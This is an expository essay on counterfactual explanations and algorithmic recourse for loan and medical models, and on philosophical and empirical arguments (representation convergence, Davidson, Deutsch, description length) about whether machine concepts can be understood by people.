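A rejected loan applicant may care less about which concepts the model used than about what would have changed the decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) argued in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* that a lender can tell applicants this without explaining how the model works. In their example, an applicant who earns £30,000 a year learns that the lender would have approved the loan at an income of £45,000. This is a counterfactual explanation, a statement of what would have had to be different for the decision to change.

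If counterfactual explanations were available for every model, it would matter much less whether people could name the model's concepts. But the example uses income, which people can see, understand and sometimes change. Pixels, genes and the sum of 2,000 weak features are harder cases.

### Finding the nearest different outcome

Wachter and colleagues search for an altered record, x′, that gets the desired output, y′, while staying as close as possible to the person's real record, x. If f is the model and d is a measure of distance, the program looks for the x′ that minimises

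λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term penalises missing the desired output, and the second penalises changing the record. The program raises λ until the output is close enough to the target. The model's weights stay fixed throughout.

To compare changes in different units, the researchers divide each change by how much that feature typically varies among people, then add the results. This measure tends to produce counterfactuals that alter only a few features, which makes them easier to read.

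Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, imagine a lender that approves a loan when salary plus five times the bank balance reaches $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000 falls $25,000 short, and would qualify with another $25,000 in salary or another $5,000 in the bank. The distance to each counterfactual is the change divided by how much that feature typically varies in the lender's data. If salaries vary by $20,000 and balances by $5,000, the distances are 1.25 and 1, so the nearest counterfactual is the higher balance. If balances varied by only $2,500, the distance for the balance would be 2 and the explanation would switch to salary, although the applicant and the approval rule would be the same. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, object that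 this kind of scaling ignores how hard each change would be for the applicant.

Wachter and colleagues want counterfactuals to help people understand a decision, contest it, and learn what to change. A person can do any one of these without the others. A borrower with a genuine default on file may understand why the lender refused the loan but be unable to remove or dispute the default. Another applicant might get a loan by reaching a specified bank balance without knowing why the balance matters. Someone whose file contains a stranger's default can have it corrected without knowing how the model uses defaults.

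### From an altered record to a possible action

Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, define recourse as a person's ability to obtain the desired outcome from a fixed model. They search only for changes that the person could make:

minimise cost(a; x), subject to f(x + a) = approval and a ∈ A(x)

Here a is a set of changes, A(x) contains every set of changes open to someone with record x, and the cost measures their difficulty. A(x) excludes impossible changes, such as getting younger, holding a fractional number of credit cards or losing a doctorate. For the linear models in the paper, the program either finds the easiest set of changes or proves that none exists. Repeating the search produces a list of alternatives. In one invented example, the applicant can go from five credit cards to three, cut a debt from $3,250 to $1,000, or open both a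 savings account and a retirement account.

This still treats each feature as if it could change alone. Karimi and colleagues suppose that people looking for a home save 30% of their salary. A $10,000 raise would then also add $3,000 to the applicant's balance, and $85,000 plus five times $28,000 is exactly $225,000. By their measure, getting the raise takes about half the effort of saving an extra $5,000 on the same salary. They therefore search for the intervention that takes the least effort, counting all the effects of each change.

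They tested this on 50 people in a German credit dataset whom a model had rated as bad risks. Actions chosen without considering causes took 39% more effort on average for one type of model and 65% more for another. They estimated the causal links by fitting straight lines to the data, so these figures are only as reliable as those estimates.

Advice can also fail when it ignores causal relationships. Barocas and colleagues point out that someone who takes a better-paid job to raise their income also resets their length of employment, which may count against them. But lenders seldom know all the relevant causal relationships. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) cites a proof that nobody can guarantee recourse without a full causal model. With less causal knowledge, a method can at best offer actions that will probably work.

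### When the altered image looks the same

For a photograph, the nearest counterfactual is usually an adversarial example, with changes too small to notice. A patient who asked what would have changed the network's verdict would see two pictures of their retina that looked identical. Wachter and colleagues acknowledged this problem and said that counterfactuals for images needed more research before people could rely on them. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, later identified conditions under which methods for producing counterfactuals are equivalent to methods for producing adversarial examples.

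Browne and Swift distinguish counterfactual explanations from adversarial examples by whether the changed features mean something to people. People know what a higher income is, but a pattern of pixel changes explains nothing to them until someone can interpret what it represents inside the network. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, argues that it also matters whether the network's new classification is correct. A slightly altered photograph that still shows a diseased eye is an adversarial example if the network now classifies it as healthy, but if the alteration removes the signs of disease, that classification is correct.

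That test is hard to apply to a machine-only concept. When nobody knows what distinguishes men's retinas from women's, nobody can look at an altered photograph and tell whether it now has a real female pattern or merely causes the network to misclassify it.

One remedy is to allow only realistic images. In *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion*, Luu, Le and colleagues (2025) identify the region that matters to a classifier, then use an image generator to make a plausible change there. But a realistic change is often larger than necessary to alter the network's output, and people may credit the part they can see. Suppose a generator widens the blood vessels and also adds a faint texture. If the vessels raise the network's score by 0.1 and the texture raises it by 0.4, the picture will look convincing but wrongly suggest that the vessels were the main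 reason.

*Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026) builds the classifier into the image generator and makes it work through named concepts. Each change to the image then has a name as well as a visible effect. But the pictures explain this new classifier, so a hospital that already uses another network would have to replace it to get these explanations. The list of names also leaves out concepts that only the machine has. If the old network relied on such a concept, the replacement must work without it, or the concept will leak in through the named ones.

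Even a perfect picture would give the patient only understanding. Nobody can decide to have a different optic disc.

### When the person can do nothing

A model that uses only features people cannot change, such as a polygenic score, offers no recourse. This may matter less in medicine than in lending. A borrower wants the decision itself to change, whereas a patient with a high score for heart disease mainly wants to avoid a heart attack, and can reduce that risk by lowering their cholesterol even though the score will stay the same.

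Even when some of their features can change, people may have no way to reverse a decision. *Prediction without Preclusion* (Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with 150 borrowers and two yes-or-no features, whether someone has applied before and whether they are at least 60. Each can change from no to yes but never back. Of the 42 people with a yes for both, 27 failed to repay and 15 repaid, so the most accurate model rejects all 42 and approves everyone else. None of the 42 can change the decision, including the 15 who repaid.

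Kothari and colleagues propose an audit to find people who have no recourse. It lists every record a person could reach and checks the model's output for each. If none leads to approval, the person has no recourse. The audit needs only the model's outputs, so it also works on opaque networks. Ordinary counterfactual methods can miss these cases because they may recommend an impossible change or stop before checking every possibility.

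*Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Friedler and Ustun, 2024) applied this idea to three public lending datasets. For the dataset from the credit-scoring company FICO, the table shows what the people rejected by each model could do.

| Type of model | No recourse | Could succeed by changing one feature | Had to change several together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 22.2% | 41.0% | 36.8% |
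| Random forest | 31.3% | 31.7% | 37.0% |
| XGBoost | 53.1% | 25.3% | 21.6% |

On another dataset, only 0.2% of the people a random forest rejected had no recourse. The choice of model and data can therefore greatly affect whether rejected people have recourse.

Lenders often explain decisions by listing the four features with the highest scores from SHAP or LIME, two methods that estimate how much each feature contributed to a decision. For the logistic regression model in the table, 77.3% of the SHAP lists and 92.7% of the LIME lists contained no feature that could lead to approval if it alone were changed.

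Cheon and colleagues instead score a feature by the share of possible changes to it that would succeed. In their example, a 24-year-old has three loans and no guarantor. The model would approve this person with two loans or none, but not with one, so the number of loans scores 2/3. Finding a guarantor would always work and scores 1, while age scores 0. A notice based on these scores would mention the guarantor and the loans, and someone whose features all score 0 would not receive a misleading list.

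An audit is more reliable when it finds no recourse than when it finds some. It normally excludes only changes that are impossible for everyone, so it may count a higher salary as available to someone who is too ill to work. Identifying people who have no recourse also does not help them by itself.

Developers can sometimes help people who lack recourse by changing the model. In data on 30,000 credit-card customers, Ustun and colleagues traced a lack of recourse to a feature that recorded whether someone had ever defaulted. They suggest recording only recent defaults, which would let people recover with time. The lender would lose any information about risk from older defaults, but the loss might be small. In the same study, adjusting a setting that controls how many features the model uses greatly changed how many people had recourse, with little effect on the model's errors.

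Barocas and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that names only the easiest changes may hide that a decision depended largely on race. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance-exam scores. The counterfactual for one Black student required a higher exam score and being white. The student could not follow this as advice, but it could be valuable evidence for a complaint. A rule that limits explanations to changes people can make would exclude this counterfactual, so a lender or university that wants to support both recourse and complaints may have to provide two explanations.

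### When countless small changes would work

The applicant with the 2,000-feature score needed to reverse 20 of the 1,020 unfavourable features to reach a 50% chance of approval. Any 20 would be enough, so there are about 5 × 10⁴¹ possible sets. If the features vary equally among people, all these sets give equally near counterfactuals, and searching for the nearest one does not narrow the choice.

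*Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) distinguishes sufficient reasons from necessary ones and finds that nearly all current methods produce one kind of sufficient reason. In the loan example, each set of 20 reversals would be sufficient, but no single feature has to be among those reversed.

Wachter and colleagues suggest giving people several varied counterfactuals, and the lists that Ustun and colleagues generate serve the same purpose. This largely solves the problem for recourse, because an applicant needs only one workable route and can choose whichever suits them, but it does little for understanding, because ten routes out of 5 × 10⁴¹ are still an arbitrary selection.

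A longer list also creates problems. Barocas and colleagues warn that a long enough list would reveal the whole model, which lenders want to keep secret. If the lender picks a few alternatives to disclose, it gains a new power over the applicant. For example, it could describe the changes that lead to a loan at the most profitable interest rate and omit those that lead to a cheaper one. To pick the most helpful changes, it would need to know about the applicant's health, family and plans. Barocas and colleagues call this an autonomy paradox, because the lender would have to intrude on people's privacy to respect their choices.

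A short list of changes also leaves out the features that must stay the same. If the applicant made the 20 changes but lost five favourable features, they would need to reverse five more features.

The direction of the required change can also be surprising. Barocas and colleagues thought a real credit model was unlikely to learn to favour lower incomes. Cheon and colleagues found this behaviour in an XGBoost model trained on public data, although not in one that a lender was using. The only change in income that would get one applicant approved, from $4,100 a month, was a drop of at least $581. Another applicant, who was using 99% of their available credit, would be approved if they cut this to 66% but not if they cut it to 55%. Advice to "use less credit" would be correct, but they could follow it and still be rejected.

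Finally, the model may change while the applicant works towards the target. *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (2020) lists a fixed model among the common assumptions of recourse methods, but lenders routinely retrain theirs. A counterfactual may also fail on another model that is just as accurate, according to *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (2021). Wachter and colleagues propose that the law treat a counterfactual as a promise, so that anyone who made the changes would get the loan. This protects the applicant, but the lender bears the cost if the old model turns out to be wrong.

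### Tests with users

Researchers have developed counterfactual explanation methods with little input from the people who might use them. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) cites a review in which only 21% of studies tested a specific counterfactual method with users, and only 7% compared methods with users. The usual measures of quality, such as how little a counterfactual changes, have had little validation with users.

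Tests of how people respond to counterfactual explanations have given mixed results. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022) describes one test in which counterfactuals affected people's responses more than three other kinds of explanation did, and other tests that found less benefit. In one study, people followed an app's advice even when it was wrong. Most of the tests used tables of data rather than images, so they are weak evidence of how patients would respond to an altered retinal photograph.

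Tailoring the advice to each person might help. One proposal is to estimate how hard each change is for a given person from comparisons between pairs of possible plans, but as of 2025 it had not been tested with real users, according to *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*. In *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach*, Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos (2025) question whether counterfactuals are the natural way to offer recourse. A plain list of important features leaves people free to use what they know about their own lives, which is an advantage when the lender knows little about them. But the list must contain features that can make a difference, as the results from Cheon and colleagues show.

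### New photographs, second tests and human review

A person who cannot change the decisive feature may still be able to change how the institution reaches its decision. For example, a patient could ask for a new photograph, a different test or a human assessment, none of which requires anyone to identify the feature.

Whether a new photograph helps depends on what caused the verdict. Suppose a network wrongly flags 100 healthy patients, 50 because of glare in the photograph and 50 because of a harmless but permanent feature of the eye. A better photograph would probably clear most of the first 50 and few of the others. *Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim, 2026) treats recourse as two decisions about the same person, with some hidden conditions changing between them and others staying the same. Its methods can estimate how often an action works from records of people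 before and after they took it. By taking two photographs of each patient, a clinic could similarly estimate how often a second one helps.

Allowing repeated attempts is risky because chance alone will eventually produce a different answer. If someone who should fail a test has a 10% chance of passing each time, and the attempts are independent, they are more likely than not to pass at least once in seven attempts. In medicine, this would mean telling some ill patients that they are healthy. An institution therefore needs to decide in advance how many attempts to allow and how to combine the results.

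A different kind of test can catch errors that a new photograph would repeat. If a network predicts high blood pressure from a photograph of a patient's retina, a nurse can measure the patient's blood pressure with a cuff. The measurement can show that the prediction is wrong, though it doesn't explain why the network made it.

Human review is less dependable when the reviewer has no independent evidence. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right to contest certain fully automated decisions, and Wachter and colleagues describe four forms a contest could take. A person could make a new decision without the algorithm, or make one after considering the algorithm's output and the objections. The algorithm could also decide again, either after a person checks the data or with no human involved. In the first form, an explanation of the original decision has no practical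 effect on the new one. In the first two, the new decision is not fully automated, so the article's safeguards no longer apply.

An ophthalmologist rechecking a photograph to verify a network's judgment of a patient's sex would do little better than guess, at least without training. But a man misclassified as a woman could easily contest the result without an explanation, because his sex can be established without the photograph. A loan applicant wrongly predicted to default can correct mistakes in their file, but if the file is accurate, they cannot prove that they would have repaid a loan they never received.

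## Arguments that any machine concept can be made intelligible

Recourse, second tests and human review can help people who do not understand the concept behind a decision. Some researchers and philosophers think people need not rely only on these measures, because they could come to understand any concept that a machine uses.

### Explanatory optimism

Ayonrinde and Jaburi call machine concepts that people could never understand "alien concepts". Their principle of explanatory optimism holds that few or no alien concepts are important to how a model behaves.

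Optimism that people can understand machine concepts has a stronger and a weaker form. The stronger form, called the universality of learned concepts, is the view that all sufficiently large learning systems arrive at the same concepts, so people would already have the machine's. The weaker form, called the universality of learnable concepts, is the view that machines may have concepts that people lack, but people can learn them from the right explanation. Either form can apply to all of a model's important concepts or only to most of them.

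The stronger form is false of today's systems, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept. But it is a claim about models of sufficient scale, and nobody has said what scale is sufficient, so the current differences between human and machine concepts don't refute it. If those differences stayed the same or grew as models improved, that would be strong evidence against it.

If the weaker claim is that people can learn all the concepts that matter to a model's behaviour, a single one that no explanation could teach to anyone would refute it. If the claim is that people can learn most of them, it would fail only if the unlearnable ones accounted for a large share of that behaviour. A failed attempt to teach a concept is poor evidence against either version, because a better explanation might succeed.

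Ayonrinde and Jaburi make the claim easier to test by requiring the explanation to be relatively short. They suggest that its length should grow more slowly than the number of weights in the model and should not depend on the number of possible inputs. This rules out a list of the model's answers to every possible input, but it still allows explanations that nobody could read. For a model with a trillion weights, an explanation whose length in words is the square root of the number of weights would run to a million words, or about 67 hours of reading. A length equal to the number of weights to the power 0.9 also grows more slowly than the model, but an explanation that long would take about 480 years to read without a break.

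They say interpretability research needs optimism that any machine concept can be made intelligible, but they leave it to others to argue that this principle is true. The need for optimism justifies investigating the principle but isn't evidence for it. The grandmasters' improvement on AlphaZero's puzzles suggests that people can learn some machine concepts, though the researchers had already discarded any that a weaker network could not learn.

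Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue for a related claim, that a successful network's features correspond to real things, by adapting the "no miracles" argument from the philosophy of science. The original argument is that scientific theories make accurate new predictions, which would be a miracle if the theories were far from the truth, so the best theories are probably close to it. Networks also make accurate new predictions, so by the same reasoning their features probably correspond to real things.

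A feature that predicts well plausibly corresponds to something real, but that may not be the thing that matters. The pneumonia networks that recognised hospitals succeeded partly because of a real difference between hospitals that was unrelated to patients' lungs. A feature can also correspond to something real that people cannot grasp, so the argument does not establish either form of optimism.

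### Convergence on one world

The stronger form has some experimental support. Huh, Cheung and colleagues argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) that AI models represent things in increasingly similar ways as they become more capable, even when their designs and training data differ. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. Photographs and sentences are like shadows of a single world, so models that learn enough from either should recover the same structure.

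Huh and colleagues describe three pressures that push models towards agreement. Fewer solutions work well for many tasks than for a few, so general models can differ less. Larger models are more likely to find the best solution, if there is one. Networks also tend to find simple solutions, which narrows the range further.

They work out the mathematics for an idealised model that learns to tell whether two things occurred close together. If it learns perfectly, the similarity it gives to a and b is

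similarity(a, b) = log [P(a and b) / (P(a) × P(b))] + constant

Suppose bread and butter each appear in 10% of scenes. If they were unrelated, they would appear together in 1% of scenes, and the logarithm of the actual rate divided by the chance rate would be 0. If they appear together in 5%, the logarithm is log 5, or about 1.6. Now suppose a camera records each event as exactly one image, and a writer records it as exactly one description. The probabilities are then the same for images as for words, so a model trained on either learns the same similarities.

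The team also compared 78 real vision models and found that those that did well on a wide range of tasks represented images more similarly to one another than the weaker ones did. To compare vision models with language models, the team took pictures from Wikipedia and their captions, listed each item's nearest neighbours in both models, and measured how much the two lists overlapped. The overlap was greater for better language models but reached only 0.16, where 1 would mean identical lists. Later researchers who followed the same procedure used 1,024 pairs and lists of ten neighbours. Unrelated lists of that kind would overlap by about 0.01, so 0.16 is well above chance, but more than eight in every ten neighbours still differ.

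### The 2026 dispute over what converges

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that some of the apparent agreement between models came from their size. One measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the similarities between all pairs of items at once. It gives a positive score even to unrelated models if they describe each item with many numbers and there are few items. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Larger models have more layers, so they are more likely to produce a good match by chance.

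To correct for this, the team shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to the pictures, and recalculated the best match many times. They used a high value from the shuffled scores as the new zero:

calibrated score = (observed − threshold) / (maximum − threshold)

If the observed score is 0.5, the threshold is 0.4 and the maximum is 1, the calibrated score is about 0.17. Scores below the threshold become zero.

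The team calibrated the scores for 204 pairs of vision and language models. Calibration lowered the correlation between a language model's ability and its CKA score from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation between ability and the overlap of nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which items are close to each other, but not on the overall arrangement or even on the distances between neighbours. For example, two models might both place "cat" closest to "dog" but differ in how much farther away they place "car". The researchers call this conclusion the Aristotelian hypothesis, after Plato's pupil, and regard it as a refinement of the Platonic representation hypothesis.

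*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that this comparison changed two things at once. The overlap of neighbours is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. The paper therefore tests a global measure that also ignores exact distances. It finds each model's minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the items, and counts the links that two models' trees share. This agreement also rises with the models' ability, but it weakens as the test requires the links' lengths to match more closely.

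Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) dispute both conclusions in *From Plato to Aristotle*. A minimum spanning tree always links each item to its nearest neighbour, and about 88% of the links the trees shared were of this kind. The supposedly global measure therefore mostly duplicated the local one. Shi and colleagues also found that calibrating the best match over all layers can remove a trend. For one family of language models, calibration changed the trend with size from 0.68 to −0.85, and they could predict the drop from the features of individual models alone. When they compared fixed layers, CKA's trend with size kept its direction after calibration. Global convergence therefore remains an open question.

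The agreement about near neighbours remained after calibration, but it also has limits. Shi and colleagues describe a study by Koepke and colleagues in which the overlap collapsed on larger sets of items unless the lists of neighbours grew in proportion. Koepke's team concluded that models share only a coarse structure. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the collapse to the test, because an item's ten nearest neighbours are closer to it in a larger set, so the models have to agree on finer distinctions.

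### From agreement between models to agreement with people

Even complete convergence between models would not show that people share their concepts. Pierucci and colleagues point out that two networks could learn the same distinction even though no human description fits it. Many adversarial changes that people cannot see fool several separately trained networks, so machines can share a sensitivity that people lack.

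An optimist could reply that people learn from the same world as machines, so they should converge on the same concepts too. Huh and colleagues cite evidence that neural networks and brains represent some things in similar ways. They also describe a study in which language models trained only on text arranged colours much as people perceive them. But they acknowledge that developers often try to imitate human thinking, which could produce the resemblance even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

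The mathematical argument also assumes that every source of data captures everything about an event. Captions leave out most of what is in a picture, and the team found that models agreed more when the captions were more detailed. A camera can record variations in a retina that are too faint for people to see, and so no written description includes them. In such cases people and machines learn from different information, and the argument gives no reason to expect them to form the same concepts.

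Huh and colleagues restrict their claim to systems that do many tasks well. They say a narrow system, such as one that predicts protein structure, may find shortcuts or representations detached from reality. The retinal networks and AlphaZero are also narrow, so their claim does not cover the best-known candidates for machine-only concepts.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds the philosophical objection that the measured alignment may partly reflect spurious correlations and that the hypothesis lacks a criterion for what a representation is about. Agreement between two models gives researchers a reason to look for a common cause, but they would still have to identify that cause before they could explain it to anyone.

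### Davidson on untranslatable concepts

The philosopher Donald Davidson questioned whether anyone could make sense of a set of concepts completely different from our own in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974). He started by tying concepts to language. On his account, two people share a conceptual scheme if each can translate what the other says, so a wholly alien scheme would be a language we could not translate at all.

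The next step is that someone who makes an assertion must have many precise beliefs and intentions, including the intention to present themselves as believing what they assert. We can hardly attribute such detailed beliefs to a speaker without translating their words. So if we could translate nothing, we would have no grounds for thinking that the noises were speech or that a conceptual scheme lay behind them. As the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptual schemes* summarises the result, nobody could be in a position to judge that other people's concepts or beliefs were radically different from their own.

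Davidson rejects a shorter version of the argument, which simply declares that untranslatable activity is not language. He thinks the claim is true but needs an argument. He also considers the objection that we might be able to translate Saturnian, and Saturnians might be able to translate Plutonian, even though we could not translate Plutonian ourselves. He replies that we would have to know that the Saturnian was really translating, and our only evidence would be our own translation of what the Saturnian told us. The same doubt arises when a language model is used to explain a chess engine's concept. The language model's fluency is no evidence that it is translating anything, although people can at least test whether its explanation predicts the engine's next moves.

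Suppose researchers find a direction in the activations of a lender's model. Increasing the activation along it by a fixed amount lowers an applicant's chance of approval by ten percentage points, and this holds for thousands of new applications. Removing the direction makes the model worse at predicting who will repay. Yet nobody can find a word or description that fits it. Pierucci and colleagues argue that researchers could identify such a state before they could say what it represents, though they leave open whether real models contain states that people cannot describe.

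The researchers would have good evidence that the model uses this distinction, and none of that evidence would depend on translating speech or attributing beliefs. So Davidson's argument gives no reason to deny that it is a concept in the thin sense of a usable distinction.

A defender of Davidson could answer that the direction is just a mechanism, like a thermostat, and that only creatures with beliefs have real concepts. That may be right, but then the argument only limits what we should call a concept. An applicant whose loan depended on this direction would still have no explanation for the decision.

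The case also differs from a total failure of translation, which is what Davidson mainly argues against. He treats partial failure separately and more briefly. A model trained on human language or chess probably shares many distinctions with people, which a teacher could start from. Davidson gives the example of simultaneity in the theory of relativity, a new idea that transformed a whole science and that people could explain in an existing language. This modestly supports the view that people can learn machine concepts.

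However, people can sometimes learn a concept without translating it. Hernández Iglesias, in *Esquemas y rudimentos*, accepts much of Davidson's attack on conceptual relativism but argues that denying the possibility of untranslatable languages conflicts with any account of how people learn languages and how languages develop. A small child cannot translate a physics lecture into the words they already know, but may understand one twenty years later. If "translatable" means translatable into a language that has had time to grow, Davidson's conclusion has little bearing on what anyone can understand today.

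### Universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch argues that people can understand anything that can be explained. The online discussion *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* quotes the argument from his book *The Beginning of Infinity*, where he replies to the astrophysicist Martin Rees. Rees had suggested that some aspects of reality may be beyond human brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's.

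Deutsch says that any limit on what people can understand would be one of two kinds. The first is a lack of speed or memory, which people can overcome with computers, as they long have with pencil and paper. Brains and computers are universal, so with enough time and memory they can carry out any computation that another computer can. The second is a limit that no amount of computing could remove. Deutsch thinks that claiming such a limit exists would amount to saying that the world is not explicable, which he compares to believing in the supernatural.

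Deutsch's treatment of the second kind of limit is hard to accept, because something could be explicable to one kind of mind and not to another. Quantum theory is not supernatural just because chimpanzees cannot understand it. Scientific American's *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?* says that science gives us reason to expect limits, because natural selection shaped human brains for reproduction rather than for understanding black holes. This reply isn't decisive, since people have learned a good deal about black holes anyway. Deutsch believes that humans passed a threshold that chimpanzees did not, after which no explanation is out of reach. Past successes can't establish this, although they do show that human understanding extends very far.

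The argument about speed and memory can be tested on the retinal network, which has 22 million weights. Suppose someone works through its calculation for one photograph by hand, doing one multiplication every five seconds, day and night. This would take about three and a half years if the network used each weight only once, and longer in practice because such networks use many of their weights repeatedly. At the end, the person would have checked every step and would know that the network's output was "male", but would not know what about the eye produced that answer.

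Ayonrinde and Jaburi call a full record of this kind the "straightforward explanation". One exists for every network and every input, and it formally proves that the network produces its output from that input. They do not consider it a good explanation because it is neither concise nor illuminating.

A person who does the arithmetic by hand also lacks the concept by the ordinary test, because they would be no better at telling whether a second photograph came from a man unless they spent another three and a half years on the arithmetic. The person, the paper and the list of weights can together sort new photographs. One participant in the online discussion argues that in such cases any understanding belongs to the whole system rather than to the person, and compares it to the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment about someone who answers questions in Chinese by following written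 rules. The participant adds that a kindergarten pupil could manipulate the symbols of logic without knowing what the steps were for, and could not work the steps out again after forgetting them.

On a more charitable reading, Deutsch is concerned with explanations and does not equate understanding with computation. He uses pencil and paper only to answer the worry about speed and memory. His argument then applies only where a good explanation exists. The lender's sum of 2,000 equally weighted features contains no principal reason for a refusal, so even a mind of unlimited power could not find one. Even if Deutsch is right that people can grasp every explanation, the applicant would have no better explanation of the refusal than the total.

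### Some person eventually, or this person now

If any of these arguments succeeded completely, it would show that every machine concept could be understood by someone at some time. It would not show that people who have been refused a loan or given a diagnosis could understand the decision themselves in time to do something about it, which is what they need. Similarly, some people can learn to perform heart surgery, but that does not mean a patient can learn it before an operation.

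The conditions that optimists attach to their claims widen the gap. Ayonrinde and Jaburi allow people sufficient time, memory devices and other cognitive tools, and accept that finding the explanation may take substantial resources. The participant who brought up Searle imagines slowly adding hardware to their own brain until they could understand anything. They add that this future self might still be unable to explain what they understood to their present self, much as they could not have explained to themselves in kindergarten how advanced algebra is used in semiconductor physics.

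Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that the best explanation depends on the concepts its audience already has and on what they want to do with it. An expert who has understood a concept may therefore have to give a layperson a much longer explanation than the one that worked for them. For example, "White's king is unsafe" may be a complete explanation for a chess player, but a beginner would first need to learn how the pieces move and why kings need shelter.

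If anyone could learn the concept behind a lender's decisions in 100 hours, the concept would be intelligible, as optimists claim. But an applicant would need two and a half weeks of full-time study to understand one refusal, and might have to learn another concept for the next lender's model. A specialist who already knew the concept could confirm that the model had applied it correctly, but the applicant would have to take the specialist's word for it.

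## Arguments that some machine concepts must stay unintelligible

Researchers and philosophers have argued that some machine concepts are beyond any human mind. They have done so by counting the distinctions a network could draw, measuring how long an explanation would have to be, and pointing to limits of the human mind. If a lender's decisions relied on such a concept, no specialist could master the concept and vouch for the decisions.

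### More distinctions than descriptions

For Pierucci and colleagues, a distinction is any way of sorting the possible states of part of a network into two groups. A description is a finite string of symbols, in words, mathematics or code. If there are more distinctions than descriptions, some distinctions have no description.

An idealised network with infinitely many states must have some groups of states that no finite string can describe. We can list all finite strings in order, shortest first, so we can also list the groups they describe. We can then build a new group from an endless sequence of different states. It includes the first state exactly when the first group on the list leaves that state out, the second state exactly when the second group leaves that one out, and so on. The new group differs from every group on the list, so no finite string describes it.

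Real networks store numbers with limited precision, so they have a finite number of states. A distinction splits these states into two groups. A complete list of the states in one group would therefore describe any distinction, though the length of the list is a problem. Ten on-off units have 2¹⁰, or 1,024, states, which allow 2¹⁰²⁴, or about 10³⁰⁸, distinctions. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ strings of 100 words, more than enough to give each distinction its own string. But twenty units have 1,048,576 states and about 10 to the power of 315,653 distinctions. Giving each of those its own string would take novel-length strings of about 67,000 words.

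To conclude anything about real models, we also need to assume that training gives a network at least one of the distinctions people cannot describe. Pierucci and colleagues accept that counting does not establish this, because most of the distinctions are arbitrary and training selects only a few. But they point out that networks can approximate a very broad range of functions, and that the theorems proving this don't require the functions to make sense to people. So a network's design doesn't prevent it from learning an unintelligible distinction, but that doesn't mean any network has learned one.

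There is also a reason, which they do not discuss, to think that every learned distinction has a manageable description. The weights that a network uses to draw a distinction are themselves a finite description of it. Suppose, for example, that a unit in the next layer switches on when a weighted sum of the twenty units passes a threshold. Twenty weights and a threshold, stored at 16 bits each, take up 336 bits, so the unit can draw at most 2³³⁶, or about 10¹⁰¹, of the possible distinctions, far fewer than the number of 100-word strings.

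A description can still be useless to a reader. Twenty-two words from the same vocabulary could encode those 336 bits, but they would be a code that explained nothing. Counting strings is therefore a poor test of what people can understand, even when there are enough strings to give each concept its own.

### When the shortest exact account is too long

A better argument uses program length. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) measures a function's complexity by the length in bits of the shortest computer program that computes it, known as its Kolmogorov complexity or description length. The choice of programming language changes this length by no more than a fixed amount. A short program can print a million heads in a row, but printing the record of a million coin tosses almost always takes a program about as long as the record. Similarly, fewer than one in 500 of the twenty units'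 possible distinctions has a program even ten bits shorter than the full list of states.

Rao treats an explanation as a simpler function that approximates the model, and proves that the two must disagree on at least one input if the explanation's program is shorter than the model's shortest program by more than a fixed amount. If they agreed on every input, the explanation's program would also compute the model, so the model's shortest program could not be longer than the explanation's. When a model has no short program, any explanation short enough for a person to hold in mind must therefore be wrong about at least one input.

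Successful networks must have some pattern, unlike a series of coin tosses. Ayonrinde and Jaburi explain that a network handles new cases by exploiting regularities, and regularities make a shorter description possible. A network can memorise random labels, but that will not help it predict the next one.

The shortest description of a machine concept may still be too long to read. The 22 million weights of the retinal network, at 32 bits each, would fill about 45 million words. That is only an upper limit, and a much shorter description may exist. No general method can find the shortest program for every function, so failing to find a shorter description doesn't show that none exists.

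A model with no short exact account could still have a useful short one, because Rao's theorem guarantees only that a short account will disagree with the model at least once. Imagine a lender whose model can receive a million different applications. It follows a simple income rule for 990,000 of them and does the opposite for the other 10,000, which are scattered without any pattern. Identifying the exceptions would take about 81,000 bits, or more than 5,000 words, but one sentence can state the income rule, which matches the model on 99% of the possible applications.

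Whether 99% is good enough depends on what the explanation is for. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that roughly steering a model requires less precision than guaranteeing its safety, and that a maximally precise explanation would include a lot of noise. The rule would give a regulator a good general picture of the lender, but it would mislead the 10,000 applicants it doesn't fit about their own applications.

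A concept can have a short exact account even when partial accounts are useless. For example, if a rule depends on whether the number of heads is odd, anyone who ignores a single coin can only guess the answer. Other concepts may have good partial accounts even though the exact one is enormous. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to measure how the error falls as they allow longer accounts.

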